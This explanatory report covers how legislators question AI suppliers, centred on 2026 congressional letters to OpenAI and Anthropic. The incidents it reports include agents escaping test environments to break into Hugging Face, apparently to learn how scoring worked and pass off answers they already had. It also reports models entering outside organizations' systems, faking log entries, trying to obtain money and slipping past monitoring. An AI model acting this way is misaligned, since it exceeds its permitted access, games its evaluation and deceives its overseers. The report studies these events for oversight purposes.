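A legislator can separate what the minister knows from what the supplier has told the department. If a minister says a model is accurate, the legislator should ask who measured its accuracy and on which version. If the supplier measured it, the committee should call the supplier and the department to the same session, so that neither can refer members to the other. The committee should also ask for the contract. Following the German constitutional court's reasoning, it should not accept a confidentiality clause alone as a ground for refusal.

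The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. An expert who read Robodebt's averaging rule could have found the fault in minutes. But a frontier model has no such rule to read, so experts would have to run it on hundreds of realistic cases, check the results, and repeat the tests when the supplier changed the model.

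GAO has no general right to a supplier's records, so before a department signs a contract, it should make sure the terms let auditors test the model and see the supplier's incident reports. A legislator can check this by asking in writing, "Does the contract allow independent auditors to test the model, and have any done so?"

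## Questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their 2026 security incidents

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress questioned OpenAI and Anthropic directly rather than through a minister or agency. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations during security tests. Legislators from both parties wrote to the companies over the next six weeks. Many of their letters are public, so outsiders can follow the questions and answers.

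| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | A Claude model enters an outside organization's systems, and Anthropic does not notice |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and says so the next day |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its test records |
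| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 31 July | The leaders of a House subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 10 August | Representative Greg Casar and colleagues send both companies questions, due on 24 August |
| 24 August | Anthropic replies |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish reports |
| 31 August | OpenAI replies |
| 2 September | Casar writes to both companies again and asks for full answers by 15 September |
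| 9 September | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley write to OpenAI, with deadlines of 24 September and 1 October |
| 30 September | Hawley's subcommittee holds a hearing, at which Sam Altman declines to testify |

### What the members asked

The House cybersecurity subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI only for a briefing. Their letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), is dated 31 July but was announced on 3 August. It has no numbered questions and no deadline. Altman had already discussed the breach with lawmakers that week, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026).

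Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent both companies written questions. His letter to OpenAI has 29 signatures and 23 numbered questions, with another 33 lettered parts (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). His letter to Anthropic has 22 signatures and 17 questions, with 28 lettered parts (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar sat on the House oversight committee, but he could not compel an answer because his party was in the minority and he did not write on the committee's behalf.

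Many of the questions were well prepared. Casar asked when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, a question that has to be answered with a date. He asked each company how often in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised limits, gave examples of what counted, and asked how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. He also asked both companies what they still did not know. His question about frequency would have been better if he had also asked how many times the models had run and how many of those runs somebody had checked.

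Other questions were easier to avoid. Casar asked both companies to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" no recurrence, a promise no careful engineer could honestly make. He also asked Anthropic whether "this forthcoming model" would undergo new tests, but his letter had not mentioned a forthcoming model, and the phrase seems to be left over from the letter to OpenAI. The number of questions was also a weakness, because a company can answer 40 parts of a long letter and appear cooperative while skipping the six most important ones.

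### How the companies replied

Anthropic replied after 14 days, on the day of the deadline, and OpenAI after 21 days, a week late. By comparison, the British departments that the chair of the Commons Procedure Committee wrote to in April took between 16 and 30 days. A letter from members of the minority can therefore get a prompt response if the subject is prominent enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied quickly, but Casar found their answers incomplete. In his second letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had referred him to a conference presentation, a blog post and reports by outside investigators, Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. He listed nine matters that remained unanswered. In his second letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had failed to "fully answer a majority" of his questions.

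The table below classifies the replies to the main questions, based on what OpenAI had published by then and on the account of Casar, who was not a neutral judge. "Partial" means that the company supplied some of the information or, in Casar's words, did not fully answer. "Evasive" means that the reply did not address the question. The labels describe the wording of the replies, not the motive, because a company may skip a question when its own investigation is unfinished.

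| Company | Question | What it supplied | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When did it learn of the break-in? | Dates, in its published report | Clear |
| OpenAI | Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model | Clear |
| OpenAI | How often did its models reach the internet without permission? | A footnote about earlier activity in May and June, with no number | Partial |
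| OpenAI | What instructions and scoring incentives did the models receive? | Descriptions in reports, but not the text | Partial |
| OpenAI | Did earlier tests include cases in which monitoring systems were disconnected? | Nothing | Evasive |
| OpenAI | How dangerous had it judged the models to be, and were the required safeguards in place? | Nothing | Evasive |
| OpenAI | How often in the past year did a model used internally exceed its limits? | Nothing | Evasive |
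| OpenAI | Did it tell the police or any government agency? | No agency's name | Evasive |
| OpenAI | Has it found every unauthorised action by these models? | Nothing | Evasive |
| OpenAI | What happened to the passwords and data the models took? | Nothing | Evasive |
| OpenAI | Will it pursue self-improving AI before it has better safeguards? | Nothing | Evasive |
| Anthropic | When did it learn of the incidents? | The date its review began, 23 July | Clear |
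| Anthropic | Did it test its explanation of the models' behaviour? | News of further experiments, with few results | Partial |
| Anthropic | Are the three incidents the only ones? | An incomplete answer | Partial |
| Anthropic | How did a model try to obtain money, and how close did it come? | An incomplete answer | Partial |
| Anthropic | How often in the past year did a model used internally exceed its limits? | Nothing | Evasive |
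| Anthropic | Which internal systems could a compromised model reach? | Nothing | Evasive |
| Anthropic | Will it pursue self-improving AI before it has better safeguards? | Nothing | Evasive |

None of these counts as a non-reply, because Casar says the companies skipped questions, not that they openly refused to answer them. An open refusal would have helped him more. If OpenAI had written that it could not discuss the stolen passwords because of a police investigation, he could have asked the police whether that was true. A gap in a long letter is also harder to notice than a witness's silence at a hearing, because readers have to compare the letter with the questions to find it.

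Casar was not entirely fair to Anthropic. He wrote that he was asking "again" whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, had observed unusual activity before 23 July. In August he had asked a different question, whether anyone had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident, and someone could notice odd network traffic without warning anyone. He also faulted Anthropic for not fully explaining which period, models and types of test its review covered, but he had not asked for those details in August. These are good questions, and his letter would have been stronger if he had presented them as new.

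### The companies' case

OpenAI could reply that it had told the public a great deal, much of it embarrassing. In its 37-page report, the company accepted that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. A busy company might reasonably refer a legislator to such a report instead of rewriting it as a letter.

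Anthropic also has a fair case. It searched for failures that its monitoring had missed and disclosed three a week after starting the search. CFO Dive reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic had also promised to investigate further and to work on an independent review with METR, a research organization that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Some of the answers Casar wanted may have depended on that work.

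Both companies had reasons not to publish their logs, the detailed records of what the models did. Attackers could learn from the logs which methods worked, and the logs may contain passwords or data belonging to the organizations that the models entered. They also contain information about unreleased models that competitors would like to see. The logs are also very long. Many of the OpenAI agents' records contain millions of tokens, which are short pieces of text, so few congressional offices could have read them.

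These grounds count against public release, which Casar requested, but not against every kind of access. OpenAI gave three outside researchers more than 1,000 unredacted records on its premises. It could have let a few committee staff see a sample on similar terms. If Casar had asked for that, the company would have needed a different reason to refuse.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report also omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents, which would probably be less useful to an attacker than the full logs. Hugging Face's report on the same attack was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI had more to protect because the research model was its own, but Hugging Face's disclosure weakens the argument that a company must keep all technical evidence secret.

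Anthropic's refusal to share logs matters most for its claim, in its reply to Casar, that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior" in the three incidents. That may be true, since the models had run without those safeguards, but as Casar pointed out, nobody outside Anthropic can test the claim without the logs. The planned METR review could settle it if Anthropic lets the reviewers repeat the tests with the safeguards on.

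### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI's reply to Casar relied heavily on an outside investigation, so the reply's value depends partly on how free the investigators were. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

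They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass off those answers as legitimate. This finding corrected a common assumption, which Casar had repeated in August, that the agents broke in to look for the answers.

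OpenAI set the terms of the work. It chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could freely describe the scope and terms of their work, but the company could remove any other non-public information from their report. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate.

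Casar called Wijk and colleagues "hand-picked investigators", and Blumenthal later asked whether OpenAI had denied them anything they requested. Their own account is more favourable to OpenAI, which first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data and shared more records each time. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text, mainly a passage about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model.

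The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. They had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had made up about 5% of the attackers. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the agents' records contained entries the agents had faked. All the fakes they found were small and obvious, but a careful fake would be harder to find. Publishing the logs would therefore not have settled every dispute.

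OpenAI's reply to Casar referred him to the investigators' report, whose narrow scope weakened the reply more than the redactions did. By agreement, the investigators did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or how OpenAI planned to prevent another attack. Eight of Casar's nine unanswered matters fell outside the seven questions. The exception was the instructions to the agents, which the investigators described but did not publish.

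The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

Such investigations may also become harder. Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, and used it to work out why they joined the attack. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Senator Blumenthal noted in his letter of 9 September that OpenAI had itself described Astra as "less monitorable" (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). If later models leave less readable reasoning, even investigators with full access will learn less from the records.

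### The senators and the September hearing

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked OpenAI seven questions. He asked for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment, and for the date OpenAI told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches. The date would be particularly useful because it would help show whether the directors could have intervened. He also asked why OpenAI had released Astra "knowing that it was more capable of evading accountability", a description OpenAI could easily spend its whole answer disputing.

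Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was better placed than Casar or Blumenthal because he chaired a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. His letter was dated 9 September, according to Deccan Chronicle. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he asked 16 questions, requested documents about the incident and OpenAI's policies, and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) adds that he wanted internal communications that would explain its leaders' decisions. Such messages would be valuable because staff wrote them before they knew that a senator would read them.

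A third senator, the Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen, instead asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That could work better than a list of questions, because the agencies employ people who can interpret the material. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the senators' inquiries by telling reporters that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. That was true, but Hawley had written because he thought the report left things out.

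Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, the day before OpenAI's answers were due. He said he had invited Altman, who declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The witnesses included Chris Painter, METR's president, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. If Hawley had waited for OpenAI's answers, he could have used them to prepare his questions. He could also have sought a subpoena for Altman, which under the committee's rules would have required a vote or the agreement of the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim.

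Painter gave the senators a clear account of the attack, but he was not one of the three people who had worked at OpenAI, and METR had already published most of what he described. Liu reports that he said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, while the investigators had written "tens of thousands". The difference may come from counting different tests, and a written follow-up could resolve it. No outside expert could tell the senators why OpenAI's managers made their decisions.

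Those decisions were the best subject for a hearing. OpenAI's report had supplied many of the dates, so The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* suggested asking why the tests restarted on 8 July, who authorised them and whether anyone had passed on the warning from late May. A senator could have asked Altman all three questions in under a minute. If he did not know who had approved the restart, the subcommittee could have asked him to provide the name later.

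Nobody from either company seems to have testified to Congress about the incidents since then. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered Blumenthal and Hawley, or whether the two companies sent Casar the fuller answers he wanted by 15 September. The three legislators could clarify this by publishing any replies, or a list of the unanswered questions.

### Where the facts came from

The public learned most of the important facts from sources other than the replies to Congress. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Reuters reported on 24 July that OpenAI had not noticed the attack for about a week. OpenAI's report then gave the timeline, including the warning in May, and Wijk and colleagues explained how the agents had cooperated.

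After those reports appeared, other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The Next Web reports that researchers found signs of at least ten more sites. Casar and his staff could not have known to ask about the German site in August. Blumenthal asked about it in September, and also asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents were using other sites.

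Casar's letters may have put some pressure on OpenAI to publish, but they did not start the investigation. The company agreed terms with the outside investigators on 29 July, 12 days before he wrote. By early August its staff were describing the attack at the Black Hat security conference.

The letters did produce a few details. OpenAI acknowledged the earlier activity in May and June in a footnote to its reply. Anthropic told Casar that its Mythos 5 model had recognised that one of its actions would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but had "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic also said it had run experiments to test whether the models really held such beliefs. Casar published a list of the information still missing, which other questioners could use.

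Casar asked OpenAI for a count of its incidents and did not get one, whereas California's attorney general, who had a subpoena, was told of more than 80 cases in which the company had lost control of agents in testing. Their questions were not exactly the same, but Casar's would have covered many of the same events.

### An honest answer that would have been wrong

Suppose a member of Congress had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in early July whether a Claude model had ever entered another organization's systems without permission. As far as anyone knows, he could have said no and believed it. But a model had done so in April, and Anthropic did not discover this for about three months. It started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

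Better questioning to expose evasion would not have revealed the April incident, because nobody at Anthropic had recognised the evidence of it in the test records. The member could have defined every term, put Amodei under oath and asked the question five times without learning about it. A subpoena for reports of past incidents would also have produced nothing about it, since nobody had written such a report.

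OpenAI's case was different because a team there did notice an agent's unauthorised activity in late May, but nobody understood what it meant or reported it to senior managers. Casar adds that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that testing continued each time. If a committee had questioned Altman in June, he might have given a wrong answer in good faith while some of his employees knew enough to correct it. Eric Wiebes was in a similar position in 2017, when he told the Dutch parliament there was no evidence of harm to parents.

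A committee could have found OpenAI's warning by asking for the team that monitored the tests, but at Anthropic someone had to search the records first. Checking a small sample would probably not have been enough. If each of the three incidents took up one of the 141,006 runs, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 runs would miss all three is about

(1 − 10,000 / 141,006)³ ≈ 0.80.

An auditor who read 10,000 records would therefore have had only about a 20% chance of finding an incident. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have had to read more than half of all the records. Automatic checks on every run are more practical, provided someone responds to the alerts.

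Before anyone knows of an incident, legislators can still usefully ask how the company would find out about one. In September, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. A committee could have asked the same questions in March, without knowing that anything was wrong. If Anthropic had said that nobody reviewed the logs, members would have known to distrust any later assurance that no model had got out.

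They should also ask what evidence supports a "no". The answer "we reviewed every run and found no unauthorised access" is reliable only if the reviewers could recognise unauthorised access when they saw it. Andy Kim said at the September hearing that many incidents involving AI agents might never become public. The companies themselves may never learn of some incidents.

### Were the companies more evasive than ministers?

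Casar's letters allow a rough comparison of the two companies' answers. The nine matters he called unanswered correspond to nine of the 23 numbered questions to OpenAI. On the generous assumption that OpenAI fully answered the rest, it answered 14 of 23, or 61%. Anthropic did not fully answer a majority of its 17 questions, so it fully answered at most eight, or 47%.

Those ceilings are close to the shares of clear replies that researchers found for politicians and officials, which ranged from 39% in some television interviews to 61% for the European Central Bank. The researchers' rules differed from Casar's, and the percentages for the two companies count whole questions, one of which had eight parts. On this evidence, the companies do not look clearly more evasive than ministers.

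However, the companies had less excuse for incomplete answers than politicians in interviews. A politician has seconds to respond, while the companies had at least two weeks, and many of Casar's questions were about facts that their staff could have looked up. The gaps were also on subjects where Casar most needed answers. A percentage that gives every question equal weight doesn't show that OpenAI was clearest about matters it had already published, and vague or silent about counts, safeguards and contact with the government.

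The letters therefore did poorly on the first test of meaningful oversight, whether questioning obtains something new. They did slightly better on whether outsiders can check the companies' accounts. Hugging Face's evidence and the outside investigation let people verify much of OpenAI's account of the attack itself, but nobody outside Anthropic could yet verify Anthropic's account to the same extent.

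The answers also came too late for an important decision, the release of OpenAI's next model, Astra. In August, Casar had asked OpenAI whether the model shared the abilities behind the attack and what new safety measures would apply to it. OpenAI released Astra three days after replying to him and 12 days before his second deadline. The House had no vote on the release and Casar could not delay it, but fuller answers might have helped customers and regulators judge whether releasing the model was sensible.

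OpenAI quarantined the research model and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and Anthropic agreed to the METR review. The incidents are a more likely cause of these changes than the letters. In Congress, Casar agreed to sponsor the House version of a bill from Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. He could do that without the companies' replies, although the missing answers gave him another argument for the bill.

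In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model gets around security controls. Such a duty could have given legislators some of the information Casar requested without their having to ask. But Anthropic did not know about its April incident until late July, so it could not have given notice earlier.
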